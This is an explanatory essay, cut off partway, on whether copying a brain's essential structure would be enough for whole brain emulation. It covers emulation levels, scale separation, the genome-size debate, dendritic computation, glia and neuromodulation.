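# Copying the Essential Parts of a Brain: Whether It Would Work, What It Would Cost and What It Means for Human-Level AI

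## What it means to copy a brain

Whole brain emulation is the attempt to build a computer model of nearly all of a brain, with internal workings close enough to the original's that it behaves as the original would. Science fiction has long called this "uploading". Technical discussion usually starts from *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) that grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reassessed the subject for worms, zebrafish larvae, fruit flies, mice and humans. Neither group could settle how much of a brain a copy has to contain, which is the source of most of the disagreement. Brains have structure at every size from single molecules to whole regions, and anyone copying one must decide what to leave out.

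### The parts of a brain

A neuron is a cell that keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. Inputs raise or lower that voltage. When it rises past a critical value, the neuron produces a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that travels along the cell's output fibre (the axon) to other neurons. Most inputs arrive on the cell's branches, called dendrites. Two neurons meet at a synapse, where a spike usually releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to spike. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through which synapses.

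The standard figure for a human brain is 86 billion neurons. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that 16 billion of them are in the cerebral cortex and that the brain also has 84 billion other cells, most of them glia. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that nobody can properly justify the 86 billion figure and that estimates range from 61 to 99 billion.

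Synapses are harder to count, and "on the order of 100 trillion" is about as precise as an estimate should be. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a human-scale model from 2024 had 600 synapses per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. At 3,000 to 6,000 synapses per neuron, 86 billion neurons would have roughly 260 to 520 trillion. *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves the result of calculations of this kind, because each synapse connects two neurons and can be counted twice.

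A connectome maps a brain's wiring at a single moment and leaves out two important processes. One is plasticity, in which synapses strengthen, weaken, form and disappear. Neuroscientists think this underlies learning and long-term memory. The other is neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine and neuropeptides change the responses of many neurons at once, often without a direct synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom note that these chemicals can switch a network from one stable firing pattern to another without changing its wiring.

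### Emulation and simulation

Zanichelli and colleagues sharpen a distinction from the 2008 roadmap. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by carrying out the same internal causal steps, at a chosen level of biophysical detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, because many different brain states could have produced the same pages.

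Sandberg and Bostrom also give the distinction in symbols. Let a brain have a state x, which changes from one moment to the next by a rule f under inputs I, and which yields outputs O through a function g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with state X and rule F simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, from nearly the same start and with the same inputs. It is an emulation if F is also the same as the brain's rule f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

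Requiring a copy to behave exactly as the original would is too strict. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow until two runs no longer resemble each other, and even a circuit of three neurons can be chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy would then do something the original might have done, though not necessarily the same thing, since noise could also make the original behave differently on a second run.

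The definition applies "at some chosen level", but it doesn't specify which level is deep enough. A program can emulate a brain at the level of whole neurons and only simulate what goes on inside each of them. People also use the words loosely. Schons calls large language models "widely successful brain simulation models" in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, but in his essay *Building Brains on a Computer* he says they are not brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's. The first usage fits the report's definition better, since a simulation can have any architecture.

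### Three different aims

Arguments about brain copies often confuse three goals: copying a particular person, making a working human-type brain that isn't a copy of any particular person's, and matching what humans can do.

Sandberg and Bostrom give a success criterion close to each of these. An "individual brain emulation" must resemble the activity of its original more than that of any other brain, and keep most of its memories and skills. If the original was an animal, someone who knew it should be able to recognise it in the emulation. A "species generic" emulation must show the full range of typical human behaviour and the full capacity to learn, but it need not remember anyone's life. A "social role-fit" emulation must be able to do, for example, everything that a particular ordinary job requires. The roadmap lists this last criterion under emulation, but a machine with no brain-like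 parts could also do the job, in which case the question of biological detail does not arise.

Copying a particular person requires different data from building a generic brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* likens reading out the state of a particular brain to knowing the weights of an artificial neural network. Copying a particular person requires that person's weights. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point out that a reconstruction which misses synapses could erase or distort memories, leaving the copy with amnesia for its own past. In a generic brain, the same errors would matter only if they stopped it from working, and a builder could presumably fill many gaps with typical values. A generic brain would still need a correct account of how synapses change, because it has to learn.

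A copy may have to meet an even higher standard if it is meant to be a way for someone to survive. According to *Biostasis*, a review of research on preserving and reviving people, a simulation may not be enough for that purpose, because many regard some of the brain's inner causal dynamics as important for first-person experience. In how much detail a copy would have to reproduce those dynamics is also in dispute.

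### The ladder of levels

To structure the argument, Sandberg and Bostrom adapted a list of eleven levels proposed by John Fiala, a workshop participant. From level 4 onwards, each level keeps what the previous one has and adds something.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Regions as modules, joined by a plan common to the species |
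| 3 | Analog network population | Activity of neurons or groups of neurons, averaged over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and the changing states of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7 | Proteome | Protein concentrations and gene expression |
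| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where they sit, and the cell's internal geometry |
| 10 | Single molecules | Positions and random behaviour of individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Simulating a brain in more detail takes more computing power, and Sandberg and Bostrom suspect that level 11, the most detailed, may not be achievable. Less detailed levels require more understanding of the brain. The mechanics of molecules is well understood, but nobody can write down what a brain region computes. A modeller at level 1 or 2 has to work that out, while a modeller at level 5 hopes that simulating the parts will reproduce the computation without anyone having to understand it first.

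A copy of a brain can safely leave out the lowest level of physical detail only if the brain has scale separation, meaning that events at a larger scale can be predicted without tracking every event at a smaller one. Computers have this property, so an emulator of an old machine can work with bits and ignore the currents in the chips. In a turbulent fluid, which lacks it, a simulation has to follow the small eddies to get the large ones right. Sandberg and Bostrom treat brain emulation as resting on the assumption that scale separation exists at some level in the brain, and accept that emulation would be infeasible if it didn't.

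In an informal poll, people at the workshop roughly agreed that they expected a model could stop at levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more hopeful about less detailed models. Two others thought that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be needed at least at first, with most of the work moving up to levels 4 and 5 once the basics were clear. Fiala thought that level 4 is the least that could capture what is specific to an individual brain, and that level 6 or deeper is probably necessary to capture the full contribution of ion channels, proteins and noisy synapses. This evidence is weak, because the roadmap thanks only thirteen participants by name and people who think brain emulation is hopeless are unlikely to attend a workshop on it.

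A much larger survey, *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), has since covered part of the same question. It collected answers from 312 neuroscientists about long-term memory, which matters mainly for copying a particular person. Of the respondents, 70.5% agreed that such memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strengths, rather than of molecular or subcellular details. This seems to favor level 4, but a majority also held that reading a memory out of a static brain would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules.

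The two answers are less at odds than they look. Some synapses are "silent" because they lack a certain receptor, and Sandberg and Bostrom report that in electron micrographs they look just like the active ones. A model could then run on synaptic strengths alone, while the scan that supplies those strengths would still have to pick out molecules. The level at which one models and the level at which one measures can differ. (Only 7% of the conference attendees invited and 12% of the memory specialists replied, so the percentages deserve some slack.)

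### What a model neuron contains

Much of the practical argument takes place between levels 4 and 5, over how much of a single neuron to keep. At level 4 the usual choice is a point neuron, which has no shape. *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, a section of an online textbook, describes the idea as a sum of inputs plus a mechanism that triggers a spike above some critical voltage. In the "leaky" version, charge also drains away. Let v be the voltage above its resting value, τ the time constant of the leak, and RI the drive, that is, the input current multiplied by the membrane's resistance. Then

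τ · dv/dt = −v + RI

When the voltage v reaches the threshold, a rule added by the modeller records a spike, resets v and briefly prevents the cell from firing again.

*Leaky Integrate-and-Fire Model Neuron*, a set of teaching notes, gives a time constant of about 20 ms. Suppose the threshold lies 15 mV above rest, and a steady drive of 20 mV switches on while the cell is at rest. Left alone, the voltage would creep up towards 20 mV:

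v(t) = 20 · (1 − e^(−t/20))

The voltage reaches 15 mV when e^(−t/20) falls to 1/4, at t = 20 · ln 4, or about 28 ms. If the cell then resets to rest and waits 4 ms, the figure used in the handout *Integrate and fire*, it will fire a little over 31 times a second. With the drive doubled to 40 mV, the first spike comes after about 9 ms, and with a drive of 15 mV or less, the cell never fires.

The model that Hodgkin and Huxley published in 1952 explains why a neuron spikes, which these equations do not. It treats the membrane as a capacitor and each kind of ion channel as a resistance that varies as the channel's gates open and close with the voltage. The spike results from the interaction between the membrane and the channels. Calculating one spike took eight hours on a hand-cranked calculator.

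A compartment model divides the neuron into connected pieces, each with its own voltage and channels. The usual guideline is to make the pieces short enough that neighbours differ by only about 5% in voltage, which means 10 micrometres or less in heavily branched cells. The extra computation is worthwhile if inputs on the same branch interact before they reach the cell body, so that parts of one neuron behave like small networks. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this might be a significant function that no point neuron could reproduce. Modellers can merge thousands of compartments into fewer, but Linssen and Koene report that the error grows gradually as more are merged and that there is no established rule for how few are enough.

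A comparison by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce, shows why the choice is difficult. By his count, the Hodgkin-Huxley model can produce 19 features of real neurons' firing and needs about 1,200 arithmetic operations per millisecond. His own compact model can produce 21 and needs only 13 operations. But it simulates the cell in the same sense as the diary example. It doesn't represent ion channels, so a drug that blocks one type of channel would have nothing in the model to act on.

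### The least that counts as an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues try to fix a lower bound, which they name a "minimal brain emulation". Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the project's website, spell out the criteria:

- it covers approximately all of the neurons
- an accurate connectome at the level of synapses constrains it
- it models the diversity of cell types
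- its neurons are at least point neurons
- it runs at the timescale of spikes

A model that passes this test is only a candidate. How faithful it is must be measured separately, by comparing it with a real brain.

The report defines a whole brain as at least 90% of the neurons, and the website defines it as at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, so the report's definition allows 8.6 billion to be missing. If all of those came from the cortex, which has 16 billion, a model could lack more than half of its cortical neurons and still count as whole. The website's definition is better because its volume requirement rules this out.

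The criteria include neither plasticity nor neuromodulation, although the report grades models on both. A connectome-based network of point neurons with fixed synapses, which is roughly what the best-known fly model is, can therefore come close to qualifying. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that a human brain emulation without synaptic change would probably be a severely confused mind, unable to form new long-term memories. It would also fail their criterion for a generic human brain, which has to be able to learn. Schons, a co-author of the 2025 report, sets a stricter standard in his own guide, which requires the full growth and pruning of connections, neurons with many compartments, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body. No existing model of any animal meets that standard.

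## The case that the essential structure is enough

Few people who hope to copy a brain believe that the copy would need every molecule. The usual view is that a brain has an essential structure, roughly its neurons, their connections and the rules by which they influence and change one another, and that a model can treat everything finer as an average. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. What a brain can do depends on how its parts affect one another, whatever the parts consist of.
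2. Brains keep working although their parts are noisy, some of their cells die and most of their molecules turn over.
3. A brain's abilities therefore cannot depend on its exact microscopic state.
4. So there is some level at which one can describe how the parts affect one another while treating whatever lies below as an average, perhaps with some noise added.
5. A model that gets the parts and their effects right at that level will behave as the brain would.

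The opening premise is less controversial than it sounds, so long as the subject is behaviour. Muscles contract because motor neurons fire, and motor neurons fire because of what other cells do to them. Someone could still hold that conscious experience requires living tissue. But Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a copy good enough to do a normal human job does not seem to depend on any strong metaphysical assumption. (They do assume that a computer can calculate whatever in brain activity makes a difference to behaviour.)

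Healthy brains keep working despite constant microscopic change. Synapses often fail to release any neurotransmitter when a spike arrives. Cells break down and rebuild most of their proteins within days or weeks. Pakkenberg and Gundersen estimated in 1997 that people lose about a tenth of the neurons in their neocortex between the ages of 20 and 90, or about 85,000 a day. People retain skills through these changes, so those skills cannot depend on the exact state of every molecule.

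### Scale separation

Sandberg and Bostrom explain the rest of the argument using scale separation, which can arise when two aspects of a system differ by orders of magnitude in size, energy or time. Besides the computer, they give the example of a laser. Its light comes from atoms interacting with an electromagnetic field, but a physicist can accurately simulate how the laser's modes (its large-scale patterns of light) grow and decay without representing the atoms.

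They think a cut-off in a brain could lie at the synapse, where a simple rule for how the synapse affects signals would replace its chemistry, or between single molecules and concentrations. They think it less likely that a model could average over minicolumns, small vertical groups of neurons in the cortex. Modellers have already had modest success simplifying synapses. Many synapses temporarily weaken or strengthen under repeated use, and one to three extra variables per synapse are usually enough to capture this.

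The roadmap also mentions an awkward experiment, in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's sensory decisions. Very small disturbances can evidently grow until they change behaviour. This is a bigger problem for a model that averages over groups of neurons than for one that averages over molecules, because the experimenters stimulated a whole cell.

If a suitable cut-off exists, a builder does not need to know much about how a brain works as a whole. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish knowing how a piece of cortex is organised and responds to signals from knowing why it is organised that way. An emulation needs a database of the parts and the local rules that update their states from moment to moment. Suppose rhythmic firing binds the features of an object into one percept. A correct simulation of the neurons would produce the rhythms even if the programmer did not know about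 them.

Supporters of this view accept that someone must know enough to recognise which data are relevant and tell whether the result works. This concession is larger than it looks, because leaving a feature out with confidence requires knowing what it does, or at least having tried removing it.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

A thought experiment from philosophy seems to reach the same conclusion faster. The best-known version is in David Chalmers's 1995 paper *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience). In it, surgeons replace one of your neurons with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron would have. The chip affects the rest of your brain just as the neuron did, so you behave as before. The surgeons then replace a second neuron, a third, and eventually all of them.

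Chalmers asks what happens to your experience as silicon replaces your neurons one by one. If the final silicon brain has no experience, then yours either vanished when a single neuron was replaced, which seems arbitrary, or faded gradually. If it faded, at some stage you would have seen only a pale red while sincerely insisting that it was vivid, even though nothing was wrong with your reasoning. Chalmers finds this implausible and concludes that experience depends on the pattern of causal organisation rather than on the material.

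The thought experiment assumes that the chips respond as the neurons did, so it can't show that a brain copy would behave like the original. It does imply that a copy can omit any detail inside a neuron that never alters what the cell does to its surroundings. But besides sending spikes, a neuron releases chemicals, grows and withdraws synapses over weeks, and reacts to hormones. A chip that did all this might have to contain a rather detailed model of the cell, and the thought experiment doesn't establish how detailed. Chalmers requires only that the organisation be fine-grained enough to determine behaviour, and uses the level of neurons as an illustration.

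### Gases, chips and hearts

Defenders of the view often point to other complex systems that people predict, copy or replace without tracking every part. The reason it is safe to ignore the detail differs from case to case.

A litre of air holds about 25 billion trillion molecules, and yet its pressure P follows from their number N, the temperature T, the volume V and a constant k:

PV = NkT

This works because air molecules are interchangeable and so numerous that random fluctuations in the total come to less than one part in 100 billion. Neurons aren't interchangeable, and swapping the connections of two of them could change a reflex. The analogy works better inside a cell, where sodium ions are interchangeable and a model can use currents and concentrations. Even there it has limits. Many synapses sit on dendritic spines, tiny bulges on a neuron's branches. At a typical resting concentration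 of 100 nanomolar, a spine with a volume of a tenth of a cubic micrometre contains about six free calcium ions, and calcium helps to trigger changes in synaptic strength. With so few ions, random fluctuations are large relative to the average, although a model could simulate them with a random number generator.

Emulated computer chips are a closer parallel, since the word "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator can ignore the currents in a chip because engineers designed the circuits to push every voltage back towards a clear 0 or 1, which discards small errors at each step. No engineer designed the brain to keep its low-level details from affecting its higher-level behaviour. Spikes are somewhat like digital signals because they are roughly all-or-nothing, but synaptic strengths, voltages in dendrites and concentrations of neuromodulators vary continuously.

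An experiment from the 1990s suggests that this last difference matters. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a reprogrammable chip, with no clock, to tell two tones apart. The algorithm found a circuit that worked by exploiting the physical quirks of that chip. Some of the chip's cells had no wired path to the output, but the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them in a constant state. An emulator that modelled only the chip's logic would have missed whatever those cells contributed, and evolution in animals has had far longer to find circuits that use such physical effects.

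Mechanical hearts have kept people alive for months and sometimes years without containing any heart muscle cells. Leaving out the cells is safe because the body mainly needs a heart to supply enough blood at a workable pressure, and doctors can specify that requirement. (A heart also releases hormones that act on the kidneys, and a pump doesn't.) Nobody can write a comparable specification for a brain. A mechanical heart also doesn't reproduce the inner workings of a real one, so the example is better evidence for rebuilding a brain's functions than for copying its structure.

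Sandberg and Bostrom use turbulence as an example of a system without scale separation, but it is a little easier to model than they suggest. Engineers routinely estimate the drag on a wing with models that replace the small eddies with an approximate formula. These models don't reproduce the exact sequence of eddies. If brains also lacked scale separation, a model might similarly reproduce some typical human behaviour without accurately copying any particular person.

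### The argument from the genome

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, has tried to show that a brain cannot contain all that much design to begin with. The biologist PZ Myers set out the sums, in order to attack them, in a 2010 post republished by Gizmodo: Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, cites a press report with these steps:

- The human genome has 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, which makes 6 billion bits, or about 800 million bytes.
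- Much of it is repetitive, so lossless compression reduces it to about 50 million bytes.
- Roughly half of that concerns the brain, leaving 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of code.

The contrast with an adult brain is enormous. To single out one of 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, so a bare list of the targets of 100 trillion synapses would fill some 450 trillion bytes, 18 million times Kurzweil's figure. The genome can't possibly list the connections one by one. Kurzweil infers that the brain must repeat a small number of designs very often. He says that the cerebellum repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and that the cortex repeats a more complicated one about a billion times. (The first number cannot be right if each module has its own Purkinje cell, the cerebellum's main output neuron, because a human has only some tens of millions of those.)

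Myers objects that the genome contains a set of molecular tools rather than the brain's design. Its conditional logic makes cells respond to their surroundings, and the brain develops through countless interactions between cells. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids, which he reckons Kurzweil's compression would shrink to about 12 bytes. Biologists couldn't work out what RHEB does from its sequence, so they had to alter one protein and measure the effect on others.

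Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed growing a brain from its genome, and had cited the genome's size only to rebut people who think a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. Myers (2010) replied in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* that one can't treat the information in a seed as a limit on the complexity of what grows from it. He wrote that counting the transistors in an Intel processor doesn't show how much information is in the software that runs on it. He accepted that the cortex repeats similar elements, but pointed out that each pyramidal neuron, the most common type there, has its own shape and connections. He argued that even a generic brain wouldn't work if these neurons were all identical.

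The comparison with software is a good objection to using the genome to estimate what it takes to copy a particular person. It is a weaker objection when the goal is a generic brain, which could acquire its own memories, as infants do. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) raises this distinction between the brain's design and its contents in Kurzweil's defense, but argues that the design itself depends on interaction with the environment.

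A more basic problem is that a short program is only enough if something can run it. Chemistry runs the genome's program in an embryo, but a computer would have to simulate that chemistry in the molecular detail that copying only the essential structure was supposed to make unnecessary. The genome's size probably limits how many separate rules for brain development could have evolved, but those rules could depend on almost any level of physical detail. Even 25 million bytes of rules could rely on ion channels, hormones and the shapes of membranes in every cell.

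### The complexity brake

The disagreement resurfaced in October 2011, when Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that a "singularity" driven by superhuman AI was not near. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that the software must come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or building an equivalent from scratch. They expected none of these by 2045.

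Their main reason was what *The Singularity Isn't Near* (Allen and Greaves, 2011) calls the complexity brake. The more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, so progress slows where Kurzweil expects it to accelerate. In a passage quoted in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, Allen and Greaves contrast a computer's billions of identical transistors with a brain in which evolution has shaped every structure for a particular job. They add, in a passage excerpted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), that neuroscientists find more variation between neurons the closer they look.

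Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, answered Allen by again pointing to the size of the genome. If every circuit had its own design, the brain would need hundreds of trillions of bytes of design information, and the genome holds far less. He said he planned to learn how types of neurons and modules process information and to use those methods in AI, not to simulate a brain from the bottom up without understanding it.

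Kurzweil is right that evolution cannot have tuned each of 100 trillion synapses separately. But development and experience can still make them all different, so the variation that Allen and Greaves describe is real whether or not the genome specifies it. The argument about size doesn't show how much of this variation a working model has to keep.

Another of Allen and Greaves's examples, which Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats, bears more directly on brain copying. They say a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate flight, because we also need to know how everything works together. Sandberg and Bostrom think copying a brain requires little understanding of the whole, but they too ask for more than a diagram. Given a bird's anatomy, the mechanics of its muscles and feathers and the physics of air, a good enough simulation should fly even if nobody involved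 has a theory of flight. The complexity brake would therefore slow down people who need to explain the brain more than people who only need its local rules. The real disagreement is whether anyone can get those rules right without first knowing what the circuits are for, and neither Allen and Greaves nor Kurzweil resolved it.

### Random variation and missing mechanisms

The weakest step in the argument is the one from premise 3 to premise 4. Noise, scattered cell death and molecular turnover show that a brain can cope with random variation in its parts, but a simplified model removes the same mechanism from every cell at once. Turnover is especially poor evidence that a model can do without a kind of molecule, because a cell normally replaces a worn-out receptor with another of the same kind. This shows that the individual molecule is dispensable, but not whether that kind of receptor is.

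Parkinson's disease shows that which neurons are lost can matter more than how many. A person can lose a couple of billion cortical neurons over a lifetime and still hold a conversation. But losing a few hundred thousand dopamine neurons in one small region of the midbrain, well under one in 100,000 of the brain's neurons, makes it hard to start walking.

Some arithmetic shows why averaging protects against one kind of error and not the other. Suppose that N equal inputs drive a neuron and that a model gets each of them wrong by a fraction ε. The relative error in the total drive is about

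ε/√N if the errors are independent, and ε if they all go the same way.

If a neuron has 5,000 inputs and a model gets the strength of each wrong by about 10%, independent errors mostly cancel and leave the total wrong by about 0.14%. The leaky neuron described earlier fires a little over 31 times a second at a drive of 20 mV, and an error of that size changes its firing rate by less than 1%. If the model instead makes every input 10% too weak, the drive falls to 18 mV and the rate drops to about 25 times a second, and if every input is 25% too weak, the neuron never fires.

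If a missing mechanism has a constant effect, the modeller can compensate by increasing the drive until the firing rate matches again. But no fixed setting can replace a mechanism whose effect varies. For example, if a neuromodulator makes a group of cells more excitable only when the animal is hungry, a model tuned on well-fed animals would fail on hungry ones. Sandberg and Bostrom think that modelling all the neuromodulatory interactions is probably crucial. In 2008 neuroscientists knew of more than 200 neuromodulators, and the roadmap reports an estimate that around 50 more transmitters remained to be found.

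The argument therefore needs a more careful version of premise 4: at some level of detail, a model can include every mechanism whose effect depends on circumstances and average over the rest. This is quite plausible, but it no longer implies that the level is a convenient one. It could be spiking neurons or the states of proteins. Opponents cite evidence from drugs, dendrites and glia largely to try to show that too many mechanisms would have to be included rather than averaged over.

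### Finding the level by experiment

The defenders' best answer is that the question can be tested. Sandberg and Bostrom propose to build emulations of small neural systems at several levels of detail and compare each with the original. If an emulation reproduces the functions that matter, enough scale separation exists for that system at the level used or above it. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest the retina as a promising early target because its structure is accessible and fairly well understood. Later, researchers could train a snail or an insect, scan its brain, and check whether the emulation retains the trained response.

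Zanichelli and colleagues agree that the level of detail needed is "a strictly empirical question" and recommend a "detail-first" strategy. Researchers would collect activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worms, zebrafish larvae and fruit flies, and use them to find out which biological factors a faithful model needs. A modeller could then remove one mechanism at a time and check how the model's behaviour changes. This would directly test the effect of systematically leaving mechanisms out, which observations of noise and cell death do not.

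The data for such a test don't exist yet. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. The closest attempts reached about 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae and about half of the neurons in the worm, typically too slowly to catch individual spikes. Sensors exist for only a small fraction of the brain's chemical signals. Recordings last minutes to hours, so a model could match all of them and still lack a mechanism that matters for remembering something a week later. Many different parameter settings can also often fit the same passive recordings, so Zanichelli and colleagues recommend that experimenters switch particular neurons on and off as well.

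Even a complete success in a fly would leave doubt about humans, because a level of detail that is enough for finding food and grooming may not be enough for learning a language. A failure would probably be better evidence about humans. If a fly model stopped working whenever its builders left out a mechanism that humans share, anyone modeling a human brain would need a good reason to leave it out.

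## The case that fine detail cannot be left out

People who think a copy needs fine detail argue that a brain has many mechanisms whose effects change with circumstances, that a network of point neurons has no parts to represent these mechanisms, and that nobody yet knows how to replace them with averages. They rarely claim that every molecule matters. Their argument is fairly weak for dendrites and much stronger for learning.

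### Dendrites

The effect of an input to a cortical neuron often depends on where on the cell it arrives. A point neuron leaves this out, because it adds up its inputs regardless of location. Many excitatory synapses use NMDA receptors, which pass much current only if the membrane around them is already excited. An input therefore has a larger effect when its neighbours on the same branch have just been active. The current lasts for tens of milliseconds, so the order of the inputs also matters.

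In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) measured how much complexity this adds. They took an existing compartment model of a large neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex and fed it random trains of input spikes. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict, from the same inputs, the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell would spike in each millisecond. They measured the cell's complexity by the size of the network needed for a good fit.

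A single artificial unit was enough to model a leaky point neuron. Modelling the layer 5 cell took seven layers of 128 units each, which accounted for 94.6% of the variance in voltage. When Beniaguev and his co-authors removed the NMDA receptors from the cell, one layer of 128 units did just as well. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives five to eight layers for the full cell. *In the Spotlight*, from ELSC, the Hebrew University's brain research centre, puts the equivalent at around 600 to 900 artificial "point neurons".

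The cell in the experiment was itself a computer program, and a second program imitated it while running several orders of magnitude faster, so the result doesn't prove that neurons are too complicated to copy. It does count against estimates that assume one simple unit per neuron, but Beniaguev and colleagues call their figure an upper bound because their search may have missed smaller networks. The experiment also did not test mechanisms that the compartment model lacked, such as changes in gene expression.

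How much of a dendrite to keep depends on what the model has to predict. According to the review *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel predicted a pyramidal neuron's average firing rate in 2003 with a network of only two layers. Beniaguev and colleagues took on the harder task of predicting individual spikes to the millisecond, and they needed a deep network only when the cell had its NMDA receptors.

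Human neurons may be harder to simplify than a rat's. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a modelled human cell could produce about 25 separate NMDA spikes in its branches at once, compared with 14 in a rat cell. Some human dendrites also respond to either of two inputs alone but not to both together. A point neuron can't do this, because if either input is enough to reach the threshold, both together are too. In the same model, however, the cell body fires when either or both inputs arrive, so it isn't clear how often this property of the dendrite affects the cell's output.

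There is also evidence that neurons can lose a lot of dendrite without much effect. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers cut whole branches off neurons in the visual cortex. The cuts destroyed thousands of synapses but did not significantly change the cells' preference for lines at a particular angle. This is reassuring about damage to single cells, but it doesn't show what would happen if every cell in the cortex lost its NMDA receptors.

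### Glia

The best-known evidence that glia take part in a brain's computations comes from zebrafish larvae. In 2019 Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues at the Janelia Research Campus placed larvae in a virtual reality where swimming normally made the scenery move past. When they switched off this feedback, the fish kept trying for tens of seconds, gave up, stayed passive for about as long, and tried again.

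The team recorded activity across the brain while this happened. Neurons that release noradrenaline fired when a swim failed. As failures accumulated, calcium built up in radial astrocytes, a type of glial cell, and the astrocytes eventually suppressed swimming. To test whether the astrocytes caused the change, the researchers destroyed some of the cells involved and activated others. Normal fish rarely pause, but according to Janelia, fish with overactive astrocytes spent more than half their time passive. *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling* later attributed the effect to purinergic signals, a family that includes ATP.

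A point-neuron model of this fish would contain the noradrenaline neurons and the swimming circuit, but not the cells between them that keep count. A single model neuron could hardly keep count instead, because a leaky neuron with a time constant of 20 ms retains only a fraction e^(−50) of an input after one second, which is effectively nothing. A loop of neurons that excite one another could keep count for longer, but a model with such a loop fitted to the behaviour would reproduce the fish's giving up through the wrong mechanism.

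Similar findings have been reported in animals besides fish. *More Than Mortar*, a review of glial biology, describes astrocytes in fly larvae that respond to relatives of noradrenaline by inhibiting dopamine neurons. The larvae need this response to startle normally and to steer by smell. In mice, *Calcium dynamics in habenular astrocytes regulate active coping within behavioral transitions* reports that disrupting calcium signals in the astrocytes of one small brain region prolonged the animals' active efforts to cope with a threat.

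All the same, what the zebrafish astrocytes do is simple enough to write down. Let A be their calcium level, F the rate of failed swims, T a time constant of some tens of seconds and k a scaling factor:

T · dA/dt = −A + kF

Swimming stops when A rises past one threshold and resumes when it falls below a lower one. The model therefore has four fitted numbers and includes no molecules. Discovering that astrocytes had this role was harder than modeling it, and nobody knows how many other roles they have in a human brain.

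### Chemical signals outside synapses

Neuromodulators can bypass synapses by drifting through the fluid between cells and acting on any cell with the right receptor. A connectome doesn't show these routes, and it may not show the receptors, which determine whether a cell responds and in which direction.

The leaky neuron from earlier shows how much this can matter. It has a threshold of 15 mV, so with a steady drive of 14 mV it never fires. Suppose a neuromodulator at concentration M scales the drive by a factor that depends on the cell's sensitivity a:

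τ · dv/dt = −v + (1 + aM) · RI

If the factor is 1.25, the drive becomes 17.5 mV and the cell fires about 23 times a second, without any change in the wiring.

A point-neuron model can include neuromodulation if someone supplies a value for each combination of cell type and chemical. With 200 neuromodulators and about 3,000 types of cell in the human brain, there would be up to 600,000 values, before allowing for chemicals that alter one another's effects. Many of the values would be zero, but a modeller can't know which without checking. Zanichelli and colleagues report that most current models still leave neuromodulation out.

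*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of one plan for copying brains, sets out the usual argument for ignoring most of this chemistry. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond even faster. In that time, a chemical can cross a synapse but cannot travel much farther. Everything else in a quick thought must therefore be electrical, and electrical signals depend on the membrane and the proteins in it.

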